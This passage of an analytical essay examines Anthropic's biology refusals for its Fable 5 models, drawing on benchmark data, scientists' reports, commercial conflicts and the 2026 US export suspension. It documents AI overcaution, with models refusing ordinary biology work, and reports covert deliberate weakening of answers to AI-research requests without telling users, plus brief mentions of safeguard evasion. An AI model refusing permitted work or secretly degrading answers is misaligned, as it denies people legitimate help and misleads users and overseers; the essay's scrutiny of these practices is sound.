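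A professional biologist can learn very little from the 85% figure about whether her own work is blocked less often. Suppose that, of 1,000 blocked questions, 850 were about health and coursework and 150 were about research. Anthropic could cut the total by 85% by allowing all the health and coursework questions and none of the research ones. The real numbers are unlikely to be that neat, but the company's list of what stayed blocked suggests that most of the improvement went to people who aren't scientists.

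Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the figure, and The Next Web repeats it as the company's claim. Users' complaints are consistent with a very broad block at launch, but no outsider seems to have measured how broad it was. The claim that Fable 5 could seriously help an attacker also rests on the company's own assessments. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which novices attempted virology-related laboratory work with or without AI help. The trial found no statistically significant overall benefit from the AI, but many participants in both groups failed to finish and the models dated from mid-2025, so it can neither support nor refute a claim about Fable 5.

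### Repeated tests of Claude Opus 5.5

The best outside evidence concerns a related model, Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026 with what it called "safeguards similar to those on Claude Fable 5.1". By then, SecureBio had decided to run BioTIER regularly, because developers publish test results from around the time of a launch and may change the safeguards afterwards.

SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5's permit score rose from 37.3% on 29 October to 56.7% on 5 November, while its refuse score stayed near 99%. SecureBio traced the change to the blocks applied around the model, so Anthropic had evidently adjusted its filter rather than the model.

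Opus 5.5's October permit score of 37.3% means it refused the equivalent of about 90 of the 144 harmless prompts. Only 60 of the 144 are near the boundary, so it must have refused at least 30 of the 84 on ordinary biology. In the July paper, Marshall and colleagues found that over-refusals clustered near the boundary, and SecureBio called over-refusal of legitimate science a "minority failure mode", but neither fully explains the October score. By 5 November, Opus 5.5 was refusing about 62 harmless prompts, nearly all of which could have been near the boundary.

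These results support Anthropic's statement, in its 9 November model card for Fable and Mythos 5.2, that it had continued to reduce false positives since releasing Fable 5.1. They don't confirm the August figure and are somewhat hard to reconcile with it, because nearly three months after Anthropic had opened Fable 5 to students' questions, a model with safeguards similar to Fable 5.1's was refusing basic biology. But Anthropic counted fallbacks in its own products, while SecureBio used a fixed set of prompts and counted every block as a refusal. SecureBio may therefore have recorded refusals where a user of Anthropic's products would have got an answer from a weaker model.

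A rise of 19 points in a week, with almost no loss on the dangerous prompts, also suggests that many of the October refusals had added little safety. Anthropic may have needed those weeks to find out which ones. But the delay burdened a student who asked about cell biology in October, and she would have had no way of knowing that the model might respond differently in November.

SecureBio also found that the refuse score of xAI's Grok 4.7 fell from 88.5% to about 80% between early October and early November, again because of changes in the blocks around the model.

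### Reports from working scientists

Reports from scientists reflect everyday laboratory work better than benchmark prompts do. Most are anecdotes, though, and they probably overrepresent refusals, because people rarely write blog posts about questions that a model answered.

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports the most careful test, in which the researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick put one question to several models in September. Doctors can look for an infection by sequencing all the DNA in a patient's sample (clinical metagenomics), but most of that DNA is human. Laboratories can first burst the human cells with saponin, a soap-like substance, and then destroy the released DNA with an enzyme. Quick, a molecular biologist, asked how saponin acts on mammalian cells and why the method works best in salty conditions.

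Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but its predecessor, Opus 5, and all four open-weight models answered. Quick scored the best open-weight answers at 85% and Opus 5's at 75%. A DeepSeek model produced one of the 85% answers in under four minutes for five cents.

This comparison is weak evidence about which models are better, because it used a single question and Quick both wrote it and graded the answers. The open-weight models earned their top marks at their maximum effort setting, while Opus 5 ran at a lower one. At that lower setting, the open-weight models scored between 60% and 75%, so Opus 5 tied for first.

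The refusal is better evidence because it doesn't depend on Quick's marking. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, both made by Anthropic, received the same question. Anthropic told users that Opus 5.5 "is more capable and has stronger safeguards as a result". A more capable model could give an attacker more help in general, but it could add little on this question, which several freely available models had already answered well. Constantinides also found Claude inconsistent from day to day. In one week, he reports, Opus refused to explain a basic term in sequence analysis but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses.

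The most serious report concerns researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. Digital Trends writes that Claude's restrictions "reportedly interfered with" them. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* says more strongly that Claude "blocked" them. Both articles retell the same Wall Street Journal investigation, which CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) dates to 25 July, so they are not independent confirmation. Neither says which Claude model was involved, what the researchers asked, how long the problem lasted or whether it delayed the outbreak response.

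The dates make it doubtful that this episode counts against Fable 5. The outbreak was presumably the one on the cruise ship MV Hondius. AJMC's *CDC Officially Ends Hantavirus Response as Outbreak Risk Recedes* (2026) reports that the agency closed its response on 24 June, nearly two months after the outbreak. Much of the work must have taken place before Anthropic launched Fable 5, so the researchers may well have been using an older Claude. In May, an anonymous user made a similar complaint about Opus 4.7 in the online discussion *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*. The user wrote that Claude had discussed the virus but flagged the chat when asked about developing a vaccine. This complaint is weak evidence alone, but it is consistent with Opus 4.7's permit score of 78.7%, the second lowest in the July study.

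A second benchmark, BioSecBench-Refusal, tests models on longer research tasks carried out step by step. It contains 61 routine tasks and 46 that conceal a hazard. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* introduces the benchmark by claiming that models too quick to refuse are disrupting legitimate work, and quotes the bioengineer Patrick Boyle, who wrote that "my daily experience is one of frustration". Boyle is a co-author of the benchmark, so his remark is better read as a motive for the research than as a finding.

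### Knowledge that leaves no refusal

None of this evidence shows how much research the refusals have delayed or how many attacks they have prevented. BioTIER's prompts are single messages in English that include no attempts to trick the model, so a patient attacker might still succeed against a model with a high refuse score. He could also use another model, since DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 prompts that SecureBio wants models to refuse. Some of those answers may have been wrong, but newer open-weight models are much better. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with the researcher Steph Guerra, reports that her team found several of them comparable to frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy.

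Refusal counts are even less informative when a filter has removed a subject from a model's training data. The model may then give a vague reply, which BioTIER counts as a refusal, or a confident wrong one, which it counts as an answer. Some of the refusals counted for gpt-oss-120b, whose training data OpenAI filtered, may therefore reflect gaps in that data.

The permit score has the same limitation. A model that had lost most of its knowledge of virology could answer every harmless question with plausible mistakes and score 100%. SecureBio plans to start grading the quality of answers, which should catch some of these cases. Until then, a company could raise its permit score by filtering training data instead of blocking questions, because the model would answer badly rather than refuse.

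## Commercial interests in where the line falls

Companies with similar expertise refuse quite different biology questions, and critics suspect that commercial motives explain some of the difference. Such motives would weaken a company's legitimacy even if its criteria were sensible, because commercial motives would not meet Daniels and Sabin's condition of relevant reasons.

Some critics think companies allow too much in order to keep customers, while others think they block too much, to protect themselves or to hold back rivals. Critics who suspect commercial bias need to specify which of these they mean, because evidence for one often counts against the other.

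A company that cared only about its own finances would calculate the cut-off, *B*/(*B* + *H*), from its own losses instead of everyone's. Suppose the lost benefit *B* is 100 and the harm *H* is 1,000,000, so the cut-off should be about one in ten thousand. If the company bears 1% of each loss, its figures are 1 and 10,000, and it arrives at the same cut-off. Its cut-off is wrong only if it bears a larger share of one loss than of the other. If it bears 1% of the lost benefit but 10% of the harm, its cut-off is about one in a hundred thousand, which is ten times too strict. If it bears 1% of the lost benefit but only 0.1% of the harm, its cut-off is about one in a thousand, which is ten times too lax.

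A company can't pay out more than it owns, so it would bear only a fraction of the losses from the worst catastrophes, which favours lax criteria. But it also earns only a subscription fee from a vaccine researcher, not the value of the vaccine, which favours strict criteria. Nobody knows how large the company's shares of the harm and the benefit are, so self-interest alone doesn't predict which way it will err.

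### Reasons to allow more

Biologists are attractive customers for AI developers. The drug industry spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year bringing new treatments to market, according to MedCity News. Genentech, Bristol Myers Squibb and Novo Nordisk use Anthropic's tools, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard. Anthropic also needs customers to use its models heavily. Most of its revenue depends on consumption, while many of its computing costs are fixed, according to *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, an NDTV Profit article on the company's IPO prospectus.

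The best-known evidence of this commercial pressure concerns OpenAI, whose executives were reportedly reluctant to refuse large numbers of biology questions. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises the same Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding worrying answers after the release, but the company lowered the risk rating that autumn. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, describes the Journal's sources as current and former employees of the major AI companies, policy advisers and weapons researchers.

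This shows that OpenAI's leaders wanted fewer refusals, but not that they wanted them for commercial reasons. They reportedly said that refusals would block health researchers, which is a good reason to set *B* high. Health researchers are also paying customers, so concern for either science or sales could have led to the same instruction. The lower rating could likewise reflect commercial pressure or better evidence about the model. An internal message about lost contracts would help settle the question, but neither summary mentions one.

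Anthropic has loosened a safeguard that customers disliked, although it concerned monitoring and not the definition of hazard. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required 30-day storage of all traffic, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. In September, it let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no retention until a replacement system was ready. Anthropic says the replacement will protect customers' privacy and still catch misuse. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Zvi, lists Fable's data retention among the reasons the company's growth slowed that quarter.

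### Reasons to block more

Companies also have financial reasons to be strict. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that people could sue it over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company also warns that a serious incident involving any company's model could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. Prospectuses typically list even unlikely risks, so these warnings show that Anthropic has considered liability, but not that liability changed where it drew the line.

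There is better evidence that the wish to release quickly affected where the line fell. Anthropic has said that it accepted an overly broad biology block so that it could release Fable 5 weeks or months sooner. Its early data showed that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and some of the fallbacks came from other safeguards, such as the one for cybersecurity. The block therefore affected few sessions, while a delay would have cost the company every sale of the new model during that time. Anthropic had a lot at stake commercially. Fable 5 cost twice as much as the Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), and it came out just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public.

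Financial interest may therefore have favoured early release, which the broad block made possible. The benefits to users that Anthropic cited are a legitimate consideration, since a programmer who waits two months also loses something. The company's own revenue isn't, and outsiders can't tell how much it influenced the decision. Biologists bore most of the burden whatever the motive.

A cheap filter also tends to be broad, but it can save little money, since O'Brien and colleagues' second check was inexpensive. A company that keeps a crude filter for long is more likely to lack staff time than money for computing.

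### Selling what the public model withholds

A company could also profit by blocking a capability for the public and selling it to selected customers. This would be the most worrying motive, because the company would gain from making its public criteria stricter than safety requires.

Anthropic charged the same for Mythos 5, the unrestricted version, as for Fable 5 at launch, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A higher price for Mythos 5 would have been the obvious sign of a commercial motive. Anthropic has also offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, although it still limits those who work in biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus models. It set up its biology access programme with the US government, which makes a purely commercial motive less likely.

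However, a developer can earn money from restricted access without charging extra for it. A drug company that wants the restricted model has a reason to sign a larger contract or stay with its current AI supplier. OpenAI's special access programme is open to institutions that already have service agreements with the company. An existing contract may make a laboratory easier to check, but lacking one doesn't make a laboratory more dangerous.

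### Anthropic's laboratory and drug programmes

The clearest potential conflict of interest is at Anthropic, which restricts other people's drug research and also does its own. In September 2026, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, its head of life sciences, confirmed to Reuters that the company had built a wet laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area. Reuters described the laboratory as a quiet project, although SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026) had already reported that Anthropic had opened wet labs for basic research. A spokesperson said the Bay Area laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery.

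But Anthropic has drug programmes. In June it announced it would do preclinical work, the research that comes before trials in people, on diseases that drug companies find financially unattractive. It had already bought the biotech start-up Coefficient Bio, for about $400 million in stock according to media reports, and put Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, on its board.

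Anthropic's staff can also use models that most outside biologists can't. Anthropic says Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times faster for its protein specialists. In one study, nine of 14 protein targets yielded strong candidates, which the company was still investigating when Fable 5 launched. A rival who asks Fable 5 professional drug-development questions gets answers from Opus instead.

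Two published results give some indication of the size of this advantage. Both concern binders, molecules that attach to a chosen protein and are an early step towards many drugs. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 and an early Mythos model produced binders for 14 of 15 targets, and that 22–35% of the individual designs worked. The usual rate is 10–15%. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*, reports a rate of 50% for the later Mythos 5.1, but from only 12 molecules. The tests may not be comparable, and all the figures come from Anthropic. They suggest that a rival with only Opus is at a disadvantage but still has a useful tool.

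The company says it blocks professional biology because the work is dual-use. One example from the launch is the viral shells that carry gene therapies, where a model that helps design a better treatment might also help design a dangerous virus. Kauderer-Abrams told Reuters that "We're not competing with pharma and biotech companies" that bring drugs to market. He said concerns about competition are part of the reason Anthropic isn't running clinical trials for now and concentrates on needs the industry would not address. The company also keeps its researchers from seeing customers' data, although two people familiar with its efforts told Reuters that customers may still worry about what it learns from their programmes.

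These commitments reduce the conflict but don't remove it. "For now" leaves Anthropic free to change its plans later, and a company can earn money from a drug without running the trials. Deutscher reasonably guesses that Anthropic may license its discoveries to drug companies. Fable also blocks drug-development questions from academic laboratories and small charities that may be working on the same neglected diseases Anthropic has chosen.

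A conflict of interest arises from a person's position, so it can exist even if she always decides honestly. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its case even if she would have been fair. Anthropic's position gives outsiders a reason to want checks on its hazard criteria, but it isn't evidence that anyone blocked a biology question to protect a drug programme. None of the reporting on the laboratory claims that anyone did.

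### The hidden limit on AI development

The strongest evidence that Anthropic has restricted potential rivals concerns AI research rather than biology. When Fable 5 detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models, it gave deliberately weakened answers without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, found the policy in one paragraph of a 319-page system card. Anthropic estimated that the policy would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

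The policy resembled tar pitting, which the Frontier Model Forum had warned about, and the users it affected included Anthropic's potential competitors. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier AI research while sabotaging others who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify "monopolistic behavior". Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared the policy would hurt people who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

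Anthropic defended the policy as a way to avoid speeding up "the actors most willing to violate these terms". Within about a day of the launch, it apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the limit visible, but didn't say it would remove it. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

Anthropic was willing to weaken answers secretly in the field where it competes most directly, so it can't expect scientists to rely on its good faith alone. It counts slightly in the company's favour that it disclosed the policy itself and that the biology block had been visible from the start. Critics can reasonably cite the episode as grounds for outside checks, but it doesn't show that the biology criteria had a commercial purpose.

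### The critics' case and the replies

The anonymous biologist whose guest essay appeared on cremieux.xyz in June accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering and poor execution, and neither charge depends on a plan to sell drugs. Nearly every technology is dual-use, the biologist argues, so anyone who wants special restrictions must show that this one has an unusually bad balance of harm and benefit. Few people now remember that the US government once classed cryptography as a munition and severely restricted it. Companies mostly build products to satisfy customers, the biologist reasons, so we should start by doubting that such a product is dangerous enough to need regulating in advance.

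The biologist also thinks Anthropic misunderstands how biology progresses, because research depends on slow experiments that extra intelligence can't replace. If so, Fable 5 would help an attacker less than Anthropic fears, and *H* should be lower. But honest researchers face the same slow experiments, so *B* should be lower too, and the cut-off might hardly move. The essay is a little inconsistent here, since it also warns that regulation could hold back models that might greatly speed up the discovery of treatments.

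Critics have interests too, and readers can't check those of an anonymous author. The site did disclose that a company called Mechanize sponsored the post.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that restriction costs it money. A blocked biologist gets a model that sells for half the price, and the company has made life sciences one of its largest areas of investment. This is a good reply to the claim that blocking is generally profitable, but a weaker one to the claim that Anthropic gains from particular blocks. A company might give up a few subscriptions to protect a valuable lead, though nobody has shown that Anthropic has done so.

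Other developers' behaviour is better evidence of whether drug interests drive strictness. In June 2025, BGR reported that ChatGPT would not give actionable steps for dual-use requests on subjects such as virology experiments and genetic engineering. The Arc Institute, a non-profit, left whole groups of viruses out of Evo 2's training data. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has a drug-discovery arm, Isomorphic Labs, but Google's Gemini refused far fewer of SecureBio's prompts than Claude did. If drug interests drove strictness, Gemini should have been among the strictest models. So few cases can't settle the question, especially as the developers differ in many other ways, but they don't fit the simple explanation that developers restrict models to protect drug programmes.

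The order of events is consistent with either commercial interest or caution. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of bioweapons questions, and it extended the block to most of biology only after it bought Coefficient Bio. But the extension also came with the release of a much more capable model, which is when a company motivated by caution would have made it.

### How outsiders could tell a motive from caution

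Outsiders can't tell from what a company blocks whether it is acting out of caution or commercial interest. The model could help an attacker most with advanced research, so a cautious company would keep professional drug development closed, as Anthropic did in its August revision, but so would a company that wanted to protect its own programmes.

Anthropic has some general protection against commercial pressure. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), explains that the law requires the company to balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake in the company elects most of the directors. Zvi points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he regards it as a good governance body but not a safety body. Even a fully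 independent trust would have only indirect influence over the person who decides whether a question about a toxin counts as hazardous.

Recusal rules would better limit these conflicts of interest. Staff who work on Anthropic's drug programmes could advise on the science but not help set the criteria for their own fields or decide which outside laboratories get access. Narasimhan would leave the room when the board discussed access for Novartis or its competitors. The company could also require its own drug designers to apply for the unrestricted model under the same rules as outsiders, and publish how long each group waited.

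Outside reviewers could then test for bias. Suppose they take 400 drug-development requests, half about diseases that Anthropic is working on and half about other diseases. Without knowing who sent the requests, they confirm that all are about equally dangerous. If the company blocked 120 of the first 200 and 60 of the other 200, danger couldn't explain the gap. The gap wouldn't prove intent, since a classifier might have picked up the pattern from its training examples, but Anthropic would owe the blocked researchers an explanation. If the two rates were about the same, the company could answer its critics with better evidence than an assurance of good faith.

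The reviewers could not sort the requests without a list of Anthropic's drug programmes. As of September, it was still unclear which diseases the company was working on, according to Business Standard.

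## How a few companies' restrictions reach scientists worldwide

Anthropic's hazard criteria also apply outside the United States, which makes its drug programmes matter more to foreign scientists. When Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology rules in August, one update changed them across its products, so a pharmacology student in Nairobi presumably got the same new rules as one in Chicago.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The model was three days old at the time, so the figure probably reflects how many people could use it more than how many had. But it also leaves out some of the company's reach, because many people use Claude through other companies' products. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian IT company, plans to give Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries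 and to build products on it for clients in healthcare and the public sector. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell the newest version through their cloud services.

A nurse whose hospital software runs on Claude may not know whose rules blocked her question. She isn't Anthropic's customer, so she can't easily complain to the company or ask it for trusted access. The hospital may not have chosen the rules either. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that some products switch automatically to the latest model.

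OpenAI, Google and others sell abroad and refuse different questions, so no single company sets the rules for world science. But the four leading closed models that SecureBio compared in July all came from American companies. A scientist who switches from one to another gets a different company's criteria and still depends on the US government.

### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees and to foreigners living in the United States, except permanent residents. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both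 models for everyone, including Americans. Older models such as Opus 4.8 stayed available.

The government was worried about cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same flaws.

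Biologists lost less than programmers did because Fable 5 was already blocking nearly all biology questions. A virologist in Berlin mostly lost help with code, statistics and writing. The episode is very good evidence of whose decisions that virologist depends on, though it reveals little about how anyone judges biological hazards.

Commerce relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets officials inform a company by letter that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries will obtain its product. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that those countries include China and Russia. Commerce used the regulation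 to cut off Canadians and Germans as well, which the firm calls unprecedented.

A company also probably exports nothing when it lets a foreigner use a model over the internet. The user receives answers but never sees the model's parameters. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that remote access to cloud software is not an export. Congress was still considering a bill that would give Commerce power over such access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have it.

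The government's best answer is probably that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable form of a program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. Lawfare found the government's legal framework "facially plausible", but that was before the letter became public. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

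The process behind the decision was no stronger than its legal basis. In July, the official in charge of export controls told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not required to (S&P Global, 2026). Four members of the House, two from each party, had already sent the Commerce Secretary twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what standards and evidence the department had used, whether freely available models had the same capability, and who could decide to restore access.

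A blocked biologist might make much the same complaints about Anthropic that the company made about the government's letter. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details and that the company had received only verbal evidence, and it wanted a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic could rightly reply that recalling a whole model is far more drastic than sending some biology questions to a weaker one. That difference is a good reason to demand more of the government than of the company, but it doesn't exempt the company from all demands.

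Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and users around the world got Fable 5 back the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce". Anthropic had worked with the government on a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, so a concern in Washington about one technique made Fable 5 stricter for programmers in every country. Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to its models and safeguards, and the company's account of the settlement mentions no other government.

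Americans at least had some means of redress during those 18 days, because their representatives could question the Commerce Secretary and an American company could sue him. A microbiologist in Dhaka had neither option. Better government oversight wouldn't necessarily help her. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, as saying that the public needs to know the most powerful American models are "being reviewed for high-end national security risks". Officials could carry out such a review well without considering how a restriction affects Bangladesh.

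### Who gets Mythos

Anthropic also decides which foreign institutions get a model that it withholds from the public. Its Project Glasswing gives selected partners access to Mythos models for defensive cybersecurity. MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries* reports that the company extended an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Most of the world's nearly 200 countries had no organisation in that expansion.

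After the June directive, being an Anthropic partner did not guarantee access to Mythos 5. On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for the model. Anthropic restored access to a group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Four days later, it was still working with the government to extend access to other partners, including the international ones. A Canadian engineer at an approved American power company could therefore have used Mythos 5 while a Canadian engineer with the same training, facing the same attackers at a Canadian power company, had to wait.

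Nothing comparable has happened in biology yet. But Anthropic developed its biology access programme with the US government, so a foreign laboratory that joins it would be taking a similar risk. A malaria group that plans a three-year project around a restricted model needs Anthropic's approval once, but depends on the US government not changing its position during the project.

### Bans on scientists in blocked countries

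Scientists in some countries can't apply at all. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, among others, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors*. Some scientists in blocked countries use it anyway. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes five such scientists or groups and led to headlines about biological weapons. None of the five cases involved Fable or Mythos.

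| Research | How far Claude helped | What Anthropic reports about its response |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the chikungunya virus, at a military research institute | A classifier blocked the requests for help with the grant application, though Claude later helped edit research outputs | Banned the accounts and told affected AI companies and government authorities |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Two of its weakest models helped with planning and data analysis, over thousands of messages | Banned the account |
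| Immune evasion in orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Banned the account |
| Designing drugs from animal venoms | Mostly unblocked | Banned the account for evading regional limits |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Mostly unblocked | Banned the account for breaking the rules on supported regions |

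The chikungunya case is the most worrying. The applicants planned to select for more harmful versions of a virus that has no licensed treatment, and such work would deserve scrutiny in any country. Anthropic was also suspicious because of the military institute, which is weaker evidence. The US Army has infectious disease laboratories that have worked on vaccines for tropical diseases, and Anthropic doesn't say in its account whether it would have viewed an application from one of them the same way.

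The venom researcher was trying to develop painkillers and antidepressants. Snake venom has led to medicines before, including the blood pressure drug captopril. Anthropic worried that the same methods could produce paralysing compounds, and noted that international assessments had raised concerns about research on such toxins in that country. But it had designed its classifier to allow this kind of work, because the aim was to stop novices from making known weapons. The researcher had largely stayed within Anthropic's hazard criteria and lost the account because of their location.

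Anthropic does not claim that these scientists meant harm. It withheld the names of people, institutions and countries, partly because it was uncertain about the researchers' aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The bans don't depend on intent, since a company can enforce its terms of use against anyone who breaks them. But the Times headline suggests harmful intent, and readers who saw only that could easily conclude that Anthropic had caught five weapons programmes.

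Anthropic treats users' efforts to conceal themselves as a warning sign. This is reasonable for a customer in London, who has no need to hide his location. But a scientist in a blocked country can't use Claude without hiding hers, whether she studies anthrax or wheat. Since every user there has to do this, it doesn't help identify the dangerous ones. Some behaviour in the five cases is more suspicious, such as the toxin researcher's instruction to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Even that has innocent explanations, such as wanting to keep unpublished work from competitors.

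Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of what it calls adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were "ordinary civilian science", and only some had notable dual-use potential. If Anthropic applies its regional rules evenly, the ordinary projects lose access along with the worrying ones.

Foreign scientists also have reason to think about who reads their questions. Anthropic writes that researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets" that are valuable for defence, and that AI companies can see things governments can't. It says it shares intelligence with authorities where appropriate, and in June it promised to give the US government its threat reports before publication. An early warning about an enhanced virus could protect people everywhere, including in the country where the work takes place. But foreign scientists, including those in supported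 countries, should know that when they describe an unpublished experiment to Claude, they may be indirectly describing it to a foreign government.

### What scientists abroad can claim

Foreign scientists have a stronger claim to scientific exchange than ordinary customers have to a product. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is partly a bargain in which members give up biological weapons and gain the right, under Article X, to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful purposes. Members must also avoid hampering one another's economic and technological development. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are all members.

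Governments have argued for decades about how far this right extends, though not with chatbots in mind. Many developing countries regard Western export controls on biological equipment as a breach of Article X. The countries that impose the controls reply that Article III forbids them to help anyone make biological weapons, and that careful controls make peaceful trade possible.

Article X doesn't bind Anthropic, because treaties of this kind bind states, so a company can refuse to sell to Iranian virologists without violating it. The treaty is more relevant when a government imposes the restriction. If Commerce had issued the June directive over biology, other members could have asked how cutting off every foreigner, whatever their research, was compatible with the fullest possible exchange. The more closely a company and the US government cooperate on who may use a biology model, the harder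 it is for the government to call the resulting exclusions private decisions.

The World Health Organization's 2022 framework for the responsible use of the life sciences is voluntary but covers more people, including companies and funders. It is meant to reduce the risks of research without losing the benefits. The WHO expects countries to adapt the framework's advice to their own circumstances, which is difficult when a single set of rules applies in every country.

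The most obvious difference in people's circumstances is which diseases they get. Chikungunya causes severe pain that can last for months, and it occurs mainly in warm countries. A biosecurity specialist in San Francisco may see it mostly as a potential weapon, while a doctor in Brazil sees patients with it. Snakebites kill roughly 100,000 people a year, mostly in poorer tropical countries. Antivenom research needs toxicology, and questions about toxicology still triggered fallbacks after Anthropic's August revision.

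In the cut-off formula, *B*, the benefit lost by blocking an honest request, is therefore larger in some countries than in others, and someone who rarely sees a disease is likely to underestimate *B*. But *H*, the harm of helping a dangerous person, may also be larger in those countries, since an engineered outbreak would kill more people where hospitals are few, so a larger *B* doesn't show that the rules should be looser for tropical diseases. Brazilian doctors might weigh both and choose a stricter rule than Anthropic's. But they know things about both that the company's staff probably don't, and nothing Anthropic has published about its August consultation shows whether it asked anyone like them.

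### Leaving for an open-weight model

A defender of the companies can answer much of this by pointing to open-weight models, many of them Chinese. A scientist who dislikes Anthropic's rules can download one, and nobody can suspend her copy.

The reply is best understood as an answer to the charge of domination. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's account, one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices at will, without having to answer to her. A servant is dominated even by a kind master who never gives an order, but much less so if she can leave and find equally good work the same day. The strength of the charge against developers therefore depends on how easily scientists can switch to an equally good model.

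For routine biology, scientists can switch to another model quite easily. Four open-weight models answered the question about bursting human cells that Claude Opus 5.5 refused. Anthropic's threat report also gives an example from actual use. The platform behind the chikungunya case served dozens of life scientists, and its developers set it up so that other companies' more permissive models handled the requests Claude would refuse.

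The same report suggests that scientists lose something by leaving Claude. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weakest models, and the orthopoxvirus researchers went through a reseller to reach Opus 5. People don't usually go to such trouble when a free download would do as well. Habit may explain part of it, and running a large model takes hardware many laboratories don't have. But some of these scientists evidently thought Claude was better.

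Anthropic accuses the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some customers' requests to Claude and returning its answers as their own. It says it counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in ten days. Anthropic competes with both companies and is the only source for the numbers. If the accusation is true, Claude's criteria applied to some users of these Chinese services, possibly including people who had left Claude. Scientists who run a downloaded model on their own computers don't have this problem.

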